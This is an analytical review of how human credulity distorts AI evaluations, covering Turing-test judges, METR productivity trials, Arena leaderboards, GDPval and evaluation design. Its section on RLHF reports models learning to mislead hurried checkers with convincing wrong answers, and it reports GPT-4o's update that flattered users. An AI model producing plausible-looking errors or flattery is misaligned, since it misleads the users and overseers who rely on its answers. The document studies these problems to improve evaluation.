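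### Judges who only read the conversation

People often encounter bots by reading what the bots wrote to someone else. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 public test, half of them with human witnesses. In the displaced test, 109 students each read 50 transcripts and judged whether the witness was human. In the inverted test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the same transcripts.

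The judges who held the original conversations were right 65 percent of the time. The table shows how the students and GPT-4 did with the transcripts.

| | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 49% | 36% |
| Real people called human | 58% | 35% |
| Best GPT-4 witness called human | 78% | 71% |
| ELIZA called human | 15% | 0% |

The students may have been worse judges, since the original judges had found the website through social media and chosen to play. But Rathi and colleagues point out that the students were about as good as the original judges at recognising people and ELIZA. They did worse mainly on the GPT witnesses. This suggests that judges can catch a simple bot by reading the conversation, but often need to question a language model to catch it.

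The students did worse on longer transcripts, even though these contain more evidence. Rathi and colleagues offer a good explanation. The original judges could stop whenever they liked, so many of the short conversations were probably ones in which the witness had quickly said something revealing.

The *Nature Human Behaviour* study also suggests that judges do better when they can question witnesses live. Its judges read conversations of up to 24 messages between two people, two machines, or one of each. They recognised 66 percent of the people and 47 percent of the machines, a d′ of about 0.34. Zhang and colleagues then built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo live. The judges were right every time, even when the human witness was trying to pass for a machine.

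Part of that perfect score came from giveaways that had little to do with skilful questioning. GPT-3.5 might say it was an AI when asked something unsafe or personal. Its replies also differed from people's in length and timing, despite efforts to disguise this. Zhang and colleagues repeated the live test with 28 judges and Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, with its safeguards turned off. This time the judges made mistakes, though they did better as the conversations got longer.

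### Practice and pay

Zhang and colleagues also tried to train judges. Participants first practiced with feedback after every answer, then took the test without it. They improved slightly, but not significantly in any of the six tasks. In one, which used recordings of eye movements, accuracy rose from 57.5 to 62 percent. The practice was short, so this is weak evidence about what weeks of it might do. Russell's experts had developed their skill over a long time through other work.

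Rathi's students got a little better over their 50 transcripts without any feedback. Many said they began by checking for formality and good grammar, but came to treat inappropriate slang and too much informality as signs of AI. This change was sensible because Jones and Bergen's persona prompts told models to write casually, and a reader may start to recognise the style after a few dozen transcripts.

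It is still unclear whether money makes judges more careful. Rahimov and colleagues paid judges a bonus for correct verdicts, and the judges did well, but they mostly faced a very small model. To measure the bonus's effect, researchers would have to offer it to a random half of the judges in a single test. Jones and Bergen list incentives and practice with feedback as things still to test.

### Language models as judges

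The idea of a machine as judge goes back to 1996, when Stuart Watt proposed the inverted test. He thought a machine with a humanlike sense of other minds should be able to spot the witnesses people can spot, and should be fooled by the ones that fool people.

In Rathi's experiment, GPT-4 failed as a judge in a different way from people. It called real people human only half as often as it did the best GPT-4 witness, and it agreed with the original judges less often than chance would produce. Yet both GPT models identified ELIZA as a machine every time, so they would have seemed excellent judges if tested on ELIZA alone. A judge can therefore pass a weak-system baseline while consistently getting stronger systems wrong.

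GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58 percent when it read 50 transcripts in a row and could look back at its earlier verdicts, although nobody told it which were correct. The students' overall accuracy was 48.6 percent. Rathi and colleagues describe GPT-4 as matching the students' 58.2 percent, but that figure is the share of real people whom the students recognised as human. With only 50 transcripts, GPT-4's 58 percent could also be luck.

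Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was a much better judge than GPT-4. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer of two answers whether it was asked to find the AI's or the human's. Its reported d′ and bias imply that it was right roughly 60 percent of the time when looking for the AI and 30 percent when looking for the human. GPT-5 was right about 85 percent of the time at both tasks, while human judges who saw the same answers were right about 65 and 55 percent of the time, respectively.

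GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its verdicts, because they only partly matched the features of the text that predicted its choices. An organiser therefore can't rely on them to learn why a witness failed. People used the clues less well but were comparatively accurate about their own reasons. Each model judged answers from its own generation, so it isn't clear how well GPT-5 would recognise another company's model.

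Programs trained to tell people from machines have mostly done better than chatbots asked for an opinion. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to sort sentences by whether a person or a machine wrote them. Given a single sentence from a conversation, their classifier recognised 65 percent of the people's sentences and 67 percent of the machines'. The human judges were much worse at recognising the machines, even though they had read whole conversations. The classifier detected Blenderbot, an older chatbot, more easily than any other program, although people had found it the hardest to detect.

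The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifiers had learned from far more examples than the people had. When Zhang and colleagues gave a classifier only as many examples as people got in the practice phase, it did about as well as people on conversations and worse on picture captions. The conversation classifier also did slightly worse than people on a chatbot absent from its training data. ChatGPT judged conversations poorly until the researchers gave it one labelled example. It then recognised 59 percent of the people and 56 percent of the machines, about as well as the human judges did overall.

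The study's totals of 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges cover five tasks besides conversation: captioning pictures, associating words, naming colours, listing objects and moving one's eyes over an image. Several of the chatbots were already years old when the paper came out.

In another result from October 2026, seven chatbots acting as judges identified just three AI participants across 98 tests (Agarwal, 2026, *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*). This result is harder to interpret because we don't know how often the chatbots mistook real people for AI. A judge who calls everybody human would also miss every AI participant, so the low count could reflect either a poor ability to tell AI from people or a strong lean towards answering "human".

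Results for speech are similar to those for text. Li (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, found that off-the-shelf models were unreliable judges of spoken conversation, while a model built on detailed human ratings was much more accurate. Hager and colleagues showed that the detector GPTZero did much better than people in the text games.

Human experts' knowledge is also hard to pass on to an AI judge. Russell and colleagues wrote a guide from the clues their expert readers used and gave it to GPT-4o. With the guide, GPT-4o caught every article that GPT-4o had written, but only one of the 30 that o1-pro had written with instructions to sound human. The five experts, deciding by vote, caught all 30.

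### Does a pass before lay judges count?

Some judges do better than others, so one could object that a machine hasn't passed until it has fooled the best of them. Turing's criterion for passing doesn't specify who should judge, though the jury he imagined in 1952 was not supposed to be expert. The phrase "average interrogator" comes from his forecast, which *Who are you?* (2026) points out is separate from the criterion.

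The objection is right if a pass means that a machine is indistinguishable from a person. One judge that can reliably tell them apart is enough to disprove that, and GPTZero did so for GPT-4.5 with its persona. But if the question is whether a machine can deceive the public, ordinary people are the right judges. GPT-4.5's 73 percent is valid evidence for that question, and a panel of experts would understate the danger.

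Better judges do less to improve the test as a measure of intelligence. Russell's readers recognised AI partly by its favourite words, and GPT-5 gave weight to dense punctuation. Both could identify a machine even if it had written the better article, and it could fool both by changing its wording, for example by learning to write "says". These judges are good at not mistaking a machine for a person, but they can still credit it with understanding it lacks or overrate its work.

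To test an ability, a judge needs to know the subject. A judge who knows chemistry may be unable to tell Claude's prose from a journalist's, but may still notice a wrong answer about chemistry and ask a follow-up question that a person or machine could answer only if it had understood the first. Experts who grade professional work have this knowledge, though they can also make mistakes. Few of Jones and Bergen's judges tested knowledge this way, and grading the answers wasn't their task.

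## Do human ratings of frontier models' work suffer from the same error?

The people who rate frontier models are often users picking the better of two replies or programmers estimating how many hours an assistant saved, and few are experts marking answers in their own subject. These raters know that a machine is involved, so they can't mistake it for a person, but they can still overestimate its work. Expectation, setting and desire all helped simple bots pass for people, and they can also affect these ratings, though they don't always raise them.

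### Help from an AI that did not exist

Hearing that an AI is helping can change how well people think they have done. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers told some participants that a new AI system would study their webcam image and choose word puzzles to suit them, though no such system existed. They told others to expect no support. Participants who had heard about the AI rated their own performance higher, but the groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

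Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to create low expectations as well as high ones. Their participants had to tell letters apart on a screen. Some were told that an AI would adapt the screen to improve their performance, and others that it would make their performance worse. Again there was no AI. Participants had high expectations whichever description they heard, and they did slightly better when they thought the AI was running, apparently because they took in information faster. A second experiment confirmed that the negative description hadn't lowered expectations.

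The two studies conflict on whether a sham AI improves people's work or only their opinion of it. If it improves only their opinion, timing the work or checking the answers will show no gain. If it also makes them concentrate harder, then a fake tool may be able to produce part of the gain seen with a real AI tool, and timing the work can't separate that part from the rest. The gain from the sham AI was small, though, and both studies used short laboratory tasks.

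### Developers who felt faster

Programmers who use real AI tools on their own projects can be wrong in the same direction. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial run between February and June 2025 by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the trial's abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

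Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed AI had saved them time, and they overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points on average. At those averages, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the developer would think it had taken roughly 80.

These developers were experts working on code they knew well, so ignorance of the subject can't explain the mistake. A more likely reason is that each task is done only once, so a developer who has just finished one with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it. Expectations can easily influence that guess. The work may also have felt quicker because it took less effort.

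The tools of early 2025 are now long out of date, and in August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer ones. For ten developers from the first trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers now expected so much of AI that they didn't want to work without it. Some stayed out of the trial, which also paid $50 an hour, down from $150. One of the original developers was torn about coming back because "I really like using AI!" Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20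 hours by hand.

Suppose that a developer's tasks are all equally long, and that AI halves the time needed for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is then about 17 percent. If the developer keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial, the measured saving will be only 10 percent. In the second trial, then, the developers' expectations affected both their opinions and which tasks got timed.

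The developers did seem to have some idea of where AI would help. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent for tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. They had made these predictions before knowing whether they could use AI.

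In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers what AI tools did for them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Looking back to March 2025, midway through the trial that found a slowdown, the median respondent reported producing 1.3 times as much value. Most respondents were not in that trial and did different work, so many of them may have been right. But seven claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of the seven, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

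METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have corrected their estimates after learning how wrong the developers had been in 2025, or they may have overcorrected. METR thinks the first explanation is slightly more likely. In Levine's work, participants who were warned became more sceptical but no more accurate, so the staff's low estimates alone don't show that they were better judges.

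The newest trial avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to speed up a program that gives an existing model further training, known as fine-tuning. Each participant had eight hours of active working time and help from one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

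Someone who was excited to get the newer model may have worked harder. But the score was the program's running time, so it didn't depend on how helpful anyone thought the model was. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

### Judgments marked down as AI-made

Raters can also underrate a machine's work because they think a machine did it. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and two European universities collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family. Some scenarios had no moral stakes. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or personal ones, such as whether to push somebody off a footbridge to stop it. Each answer was a yes or no with a written justification.

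Another 153 people then read the answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess, and were right 64 percent of the time in the set with the older model's answers and 71 percent in the set with the newer model's. They agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who wrote them. In the personal dilemmas, though, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with people's.

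That contrast comes from combining the two sets. Within the personal dilemmas, readers significantly preferred the AI's answers only with the newer model, and agreed significantly less with answers they took for an AI's only with the older one. Garcia and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors, then showed the results to 77 new people. Correct guesses fell below 60 percent, but these readers still agreed less with answers they took for an AI's.

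Garcia and colleagues suggest that people favour their own group and may find it uncomfortable to share a machine's moral judgment. If so, readers gave a text lower marks because they believed a machine wrote it. But their opinion of the text could also have shaped their belief about its source, since nobody assigned those beliefs and each reader judged both the source and the content of the same text. A reader who found a justification repugnant may have concluded that no human could have written it.

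Experiments that attribute the same advice to different advisers are better evidence that the label itself matters. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four such experiments, with more than 2,600 participants in total. People trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. They also trusted advisers less when they recommended harming a few people for the greater good.

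In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, American adults compared ten pairs of passages about why an action was or wasn't wrong, assuming that people had written them all. They then learned that each pair included an AI's passage and tried to pick it out. They could tell the difference. Aharoni, one of the researchers, is quoted in Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* as saying that this was apparently because they had rated ChatGPT's answers as superior. So raters do use quality as a clue to the source, as the alternative explanation of Garcia and colleagues' results requires, although here they attributed the better answers to AI.

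The two models in the 2026 study are several generations old, so people's agreement with their answers is weak evidence about today's models. The effect of the label may have changed less, since it depends on what people think of AI.

### Votes between unnamed models

Public preference leaderboards hide which model wrote each answer, so a model's reputation can't affect the votes unless voters recognise its style. On the best known, Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a request, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores that predict how often one model will beat another. On the usual scale for such scores, and leaving out ties,

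chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology news site, lists the scores for 23 to 29 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1512, and Claude Opus 4.8 was thirtieth with 1482. By the formula, Gemini 4 Carbon would win about 52 percent of votes against either of the models with 1512, and only 56 percent against Claude Opus 4.8.

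A week earlier, IT之家 had reported that Claude Fable 5.2's first score was 1503, the same as Claude Opus 4.6's. Yet in METR's pilot, people working with Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5, were 1.8 times as fast as people working with Opus 4.6. The voters missed a large difference in ability, much as the Turing test judges did when they rated GPT-4o level with ELIZA.

Voters may see little difference between the two Claude models because both can answer most everyday questions well. Small talk hid ELIZA's limits in a similar way. Eight hours of engineering gives the better model many chances to get ahead, so credulity is probably not the main reason the votes and the engineering results differ. The scores also have margins of error, and a single optimisation task can exaggerate how much better one model is in general.

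*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that these leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users, "rather than performance in sustained, consequential, multi-turn tasks". That seems right about long tasks, but the paper is too dismissive of the voters. Some of them run the code they asked for or already know the answer to their question, so their votes reflect whether the answer was correct. The leaderboards don't show how many voters are in this group.

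### Length, headings and bold type

An answer can look thorough because it is long and neatly laid out. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much this influenced the votes. The ordinary calculation explains each vote by the difference in strength between the two models. They added a term for the difference in length, and similar ones for the number of headings, lists and passages in bold:

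log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B) + formatting terms

The number γ measures how much voters reward length, and the votes are used to estimate both γ and the models' strengths. Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes the same difference count for more when the answers are short. Twenty extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) count for 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but for 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

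Suppose γ is 0.75, an invented figure. If two models are equally strong but one writes answers twice as long, the longer answers will win 56 percent of the votes. The first model on the November leaderboard has the same advantage over the thirtieth.

Length mattered much more than formatting. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

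The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. An answer may be longer because it includes the reasoning behind the result, and the calculation can't distinguish this from padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which arises because they analysed existing votes and did not vary the length themselves. They planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

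This kind of adjustment also covers only the features that somebody has thought to count. LMArena, as the leaderboard's operator was then called, later noticed that newer models were more emotionally expressive and proposed a similar adjustment for sentiment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for an answer's loading time as well as its length and formatting. Shared errors in a Turing test are harder to remove than the effect of length, because nobody can count how closely a witness fits the judges' idea of a person.

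### Picking the best of 27 scores

A leaderboard's rules can inflate a score even when every voter is careful. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and disclose only the scores they liked. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each one's measured score has a standard error of about ten points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. In the November table, only 15 points separated first place from fourth.

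Testing the chosen version again with new voters would remove this luck, but not the benefit of choosing the version that best suits the voters' tastes. For example, Jones and Bergen measured their persona prompt's 73 percent with new judges, but they had picked the prompt because it had succeeded with earlier ones.

Companies can also train their models on what voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the arena's data and Google 19.2 percent. Even limited extra data from the arena could improve a model's results on ArenaHard, a test built from the same sort of requests, by up to 112 percent in relative terms. Part of that gain may be real improvement at answering such requests, but the study warns that developers who optimise for the arena could raise their results there without making their models better in general.

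### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Developers also train models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters pick the better of two answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the model gets rewarded for both.

Wen and colleagues tested for this error in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on human approval, then gave people only a few minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage or solution to a programming problem. After training, people approved more answers, but the models weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

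The checkers had no reason to want the answers to be right, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. They were short of time, and the training had favoured answers that look correct to a person in a hurry. The models in that experiment are now old, and more time or better tools might have helped the checkers. But the problem doesn't depend on weak models, because a stronger model can write more convincing mistakes, though it should also make fewer.

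The appeal of flattery is closer to Epstein's wish to believe that somebody cared about him. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable, praising users and endorsing doubtful ideas. OpenAI explained that the update had done well in trials with users, and that its training had given more weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Some of the company's own testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers.

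People can enjoy praise without taking it seriously, so a thumbs-up doesn't show that a user believed a compliment. Some of Ashley Madison's customers may likewise have enjoyed messages they thought were fake. Whether the user believed the compliment hardly matters for training, because the model receives the same reward either way.

Fondness for AI tools might explain some of the developers' overestimates too. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep the tools for a month. But people also grow fond of tools that help them, so this can't show whether fondness biased their estimates. The question was also hypothetical, so respondents could name a high figure without losing any pay.

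### Results that don't depend on a rater

One can object that much of what frontier models do doesn't depend on anyone's approval. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Sophie Huiberts, an optimisation researcher, described it that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The conjecture says that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron, the counterpart of a solid with flat faces. A path counts as short if its number of edges grows no faster than some fixed power of the polyhedron's size.

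The disproof passed a check by Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. How well a proof is written doesn't affect the result, and Lean would reject a stock reply like ELIZA's "Please go on." People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the conjecture, but they can do that without following the whole proof.

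The evidence that frontier models have real ability goes beyond human ratings, so ELIZA's success doesn't show that they lack it. Users' favourable verdicts were almost the only evidence that ELIZA's DOCTOR script had any ability. Frontier models receive such verdicts too, but they have also produced proofs that a computer has checked and programs that measurably run faster. Those results would stand even if every preference vote were mistaken.

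The answer covers only the abilities we can check this way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 times when it included models from other companies. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

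Outsiders also can't check much of that evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, to protect confidential information. The investigators also say that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on the investigators' judgment, even though many of the results were scores on tasks with clear answers.

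Models can also do well on benchmarks and still fall short of the standards of people who know a job well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. There are no fixed rules for judging this kind of work, as there are for a proof in Lean, so somebody still has to read it.

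## How should an evaluation be designed to control for credulity?

When an evaluation needs people to read a model's work or talk to it, no single control will keep their credulity from affecting the score, because credulity has several causes. Researchers have tried most of the available controls, but seldom together.

| Control | What it guards against | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
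| A weak system and real people in every batch | Guessing, and drift in what judges expect | Extra games, and people to play them | Errors that help only strong systems |
| Direct comparison instead of single verdicts | A lean towards one answer | A human witness or human-made answer each time | Wrong ideas that judges share |
| Hiding the source and matching the style | Opinions about AI, and a taste for polish | Rewriting, which can remove real quality | Content that gives the source away |
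| Telling judges the true odds, or varying them | Surprise | Many conversations with people if machines are to be rare | How people judge when nobody has raised the question |
| Payment for accuracy | Inattention, and hoping for one answer | Money, and a known right answer | Honest mistakes |
| Longer and more hostile questioning | Personas and settings that excuse odd replies | Judges' and witnesses' time | Weaknesses that nobody thinks to probe |
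| Recording expectations before and reasons after | Not knowing why judges erred | Questions that may themselves raise suspicion | The errors, which it helps explain but doesn't prevent |
| Checkable tasks scored beside the ratings | Approval of wrong work | An expert to write the tasks and answers | Work that has no right answer |

### Why ELIZA is not enough

The baseline has to be tested with the same judges and in the same weeks as the system under test, because the meaning of a score changes over time. Judges at the first Loebner contests recognised ELIZA's technique at once, while some recent judges chose ELIZA because it was so unlike the AI they knew. Scores for real people change too. Jones and Bergen suggested in 2024 that their human witnesses scored only 67 percent because judges now expect more of machines and so mistake more people for them.

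ELIZA also differs from a modern chatbot in too many ways. It lacks fluency, general knowledge and an assistant's manners as well as understanding, so when judges reject it, we can't tell which of these they missed. Jones and Bergen conceded that critics could always ask for a more demanding baseline. Their later test added GPT-4o without a persona, but that model is fluent and hardly weak, and it probably lost because it sounded like an assistant. Neither baseline shows how judges would score a witness that chats naturally and casually but understands almost nothing.

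RANDOM-PARRY, which printed PARRY's own replies at random, came closer to this in 1973. An organiser could run a similar test on GPT-4.5 with its persona by answering each judge with replies the model had given to other judges. If the shuffled replies won nearly as often as the real ones, following the conversation would have contributed little to GPT-4.5's 73 percent win rate. Such a result seems unlikely with judges who ask direct questions, but replies of under five words fit a surprising number of those questions.

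A very small language model with a good persona prompt is another candidate for the baseline. Rahimov and colleagues tested one that won nine of its 31 games. That result is compatible with a true win rate from 16 to 47 percent, so the model would need to play many more games to serve as a baseline.

In a test of work quality, the equivalent is a polished piece of work with a serious mistake in it. A specialist could take a sound financial report and change one figure so that the conclusion no longer follows, leaving the prose and layout alone. Suppose graders accept 80 percent of the sound reports and 70 percent of the damaged ones. A model that always got the figures wrong could then get about 70 percent approval, only ten points less than a model that always got them right. Planting such errors takes skill, since trivial ones don't test credulity. A grader may also miss an error because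 of a deadline rather than the report's polish.

### Experts who don't know whose work they are grading

OpenAI's GDPval is the best-known evaluation of professional work that hides the source from expert judges. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. OpenAI then calculated how often each model's work ranked at least as high as the human expert's. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the graders justified their choices in writing.

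The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time. Newer models have since replaced it, so the figure is useful here mainly as an example of how to read such scores. Ties count in the model's favour, so a score of 50 percent would not mean that the model equalled the experts. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, a model exactly as good as the experts would win or tie 55 percent of the time.

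The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but didn't change style or content. They acknowledge that graders may have guessed where some of the work came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. To find out whether this matters, an organiser could tell a randomly chosen half of the graders the true source of each piece. Comparing the two halves' rankings would show how knowing the source affects graders, without deceiving any of them. A small difference would suggest that correct guesses did little harm.

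Style is harder to control for because it is part of what clients pay for. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, such as calculating correctly. When OpenAI's researchers told GPT-5 to check its work and its layout more carefully, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from removing stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Graders were right to count the squares, since a client would object to them too, but the ranking would mislead anyone who used it to compare the models' reasoning. Removing the formatting would help with that comparison but spoil the score as a measure of finished work, so it makes sense to grade a sample both with and without formatting.

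Pairs of experts in GDPval agreed 71 percent of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that each comparison has a right answer and that experts err independently, each expert would be right about 82 percent of the time. But a shared bias toward good layout would make experts agree more often without making them more accurate. All seven systems were capable models, so the results don't show how often well-presented but wrong work would have beaten the human's. A damaged report would have been most useful here as a baseline.

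Hour-long comparisons are also expensive. Three experts graded each of a model's three attempts at every task, for a total of 1,980 gradings per model. OpenAI therefore trained an automated grader, which agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, though the company still recommends human experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge work on GDPval tasks, hides the source of each piece and balances the order in which the two pieces appear. Gemini and two other AI judges agreed pairwise 72 to 77 percent of the time. That is slightly more often than the human experts agreed with each other, but the models may agree because similar training gave them similar preferences.

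### What judges are told, paid and asked

In a two-party test, the organiser can measure how much judges' expectations affect their verdicts by varying the share of witnesses that are machines and telling each judge the true share. However, a low share requires many more conversations. If only a tenth of witnesses are machines, collecting 200 conversations with machines means also holding 1,800 with people.

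Paying for accuracy works best if judges state a probability, because they then have no reason to exaggerate. One standard rule is

payment = $1 × [1 − (p − x)²]

Here p is the judge's stated probability that the witness is a machine, and x is 1 if it is a machine and 0 if it isn't. A judge who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the witness is a machine can expect 79 cents for saying so, but only 70 cents for claiming to be certain that it is. This payment rule can't be used for preference ratings, because they have no known correct answer. Rewarding raters who agree with one another would only encourage them to guess the most popular answer.

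Jones and Bergen suggest running tests of an hour or several hours, and studying whether people can learn the techniques that worked best, such as typing gibberish. Extra time alone doesn't make the questioning more demanding, since judges can fill an hour with small talk. An organiser could give a random half of the judges a sheet of the techniques, though a published sheet would stop being useful once developers trained their models on it.

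Jones and Bergen asked participants how intelligent they thought AI was only after all eight rounds, when the games might already have changed their minds. Asking beforehand avoids that but may put people on their guard, so it is safer to ask only a random half beforehand. Timing is less of a problem for judges' reasons for their verdicts, which they can only give afterwards.

The most direct way to check ratings is to use questions with known answers. The organiser can then count how often raters approve right answers and how often they approve wrong ones. Without the second count, the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have appeared to improve after training on human approval.

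### How many games are enough?

Suppose that an organiser wants to show that a chatbot's win rate in a three-party test is within ten points of 50 percent. As in the equivalence tests described earlier, the data must rule out both 40 percent and 60 percent, each at the 5 percent level. The organiser also wants 80 percent power, meaning a four in five chance of success if the chatbot's true win rate is exactly 50 percent. The number of games is then

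n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 214

The 1.645 is the bell-curve cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. Two tests must succeed, so each may fail only 10 percent of the time, which gives the 1.282. The product 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a single verdict, and 0.10 is the margin.

This assumes that every game is independent. If each judge plays four games against the chatbot, one credulous judge can make the same mistake four times. The intraclass correlation measures how alike a judge's verdicts are, from 0 if they are no more alike than different judges' verdicts to 1 if they are always the same. With a correlation of 0.1, the organiser needs

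214 × (1 + 3 × 0.1) ≈ 278 games

That takes 70 judges, whereas 214 independent games take 214, so repeated games still help if judges are hard to find. But the 0.1 is only an assumption, and a pilot study should check it. At 0.3, the total rises to about 407 games.

The plan is also optimistic in assuming that the chatbot's true win rate is 50 percent. A true rate of 45 percent is still within the ten-point margin, but the organiser would need about 610 independent games to have the same chance of showing this. A five-point margin would require about 856 games even with a true rate of 50 percent.

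Jones and Bergen's judges also played four games each, but they normally met any one machine only once, so a credulous judge could add only one mistake to that machine's score. Their study wasn't meant as an equivalence test, and it had too few games for one with this margin. GPT-4.5 with its persona played 107 games with the students. With that many games, a machine exactly as convincing as a person would have had about a one in three chance of passing the test. It would have had almost no chance with 70 games, the number that LLaMa without a persona played with the paid workers.

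The baselines also need enough games, about 20 to show that a program with ELIZA's 23 percent win rate is below 50 percent and about 140 to estimate that rate to within seven percentage points. In a practical design, 214 judges would each play three games in random order: one against the chatbot, one against ELIZA and one against the chatbot's shuffled replies. At 15 minutes each, the 642 games would take 321 hours of people's time, counting both the judge and the human witness in every game. That is about a sixth of the time GDPval's method would take for one model if experts graded each comparison separately.

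The human witnesses should get instructions as good as the machine's, and the organiser should pay them for being convincing. Otherwise a win rate of 50 percent may only mean that the chatbot was as convincing as an unmotivated volunteer.

### Judges who don't know that they are judges

All 214 of those judges would know that one witness was a machine. In 2024 Jones and Bergen argued that tests with such judges probably give a lower bound on how often machines deceive people in ordinary life, where people aren't looking out for them. That seems right for a short chat, but it is less certain for a friendship or a fraud that has to last for months, since a bot then has more chances to give itself away. Testing people who haven't been warned would give a more direct answer, but it means deceiving them.

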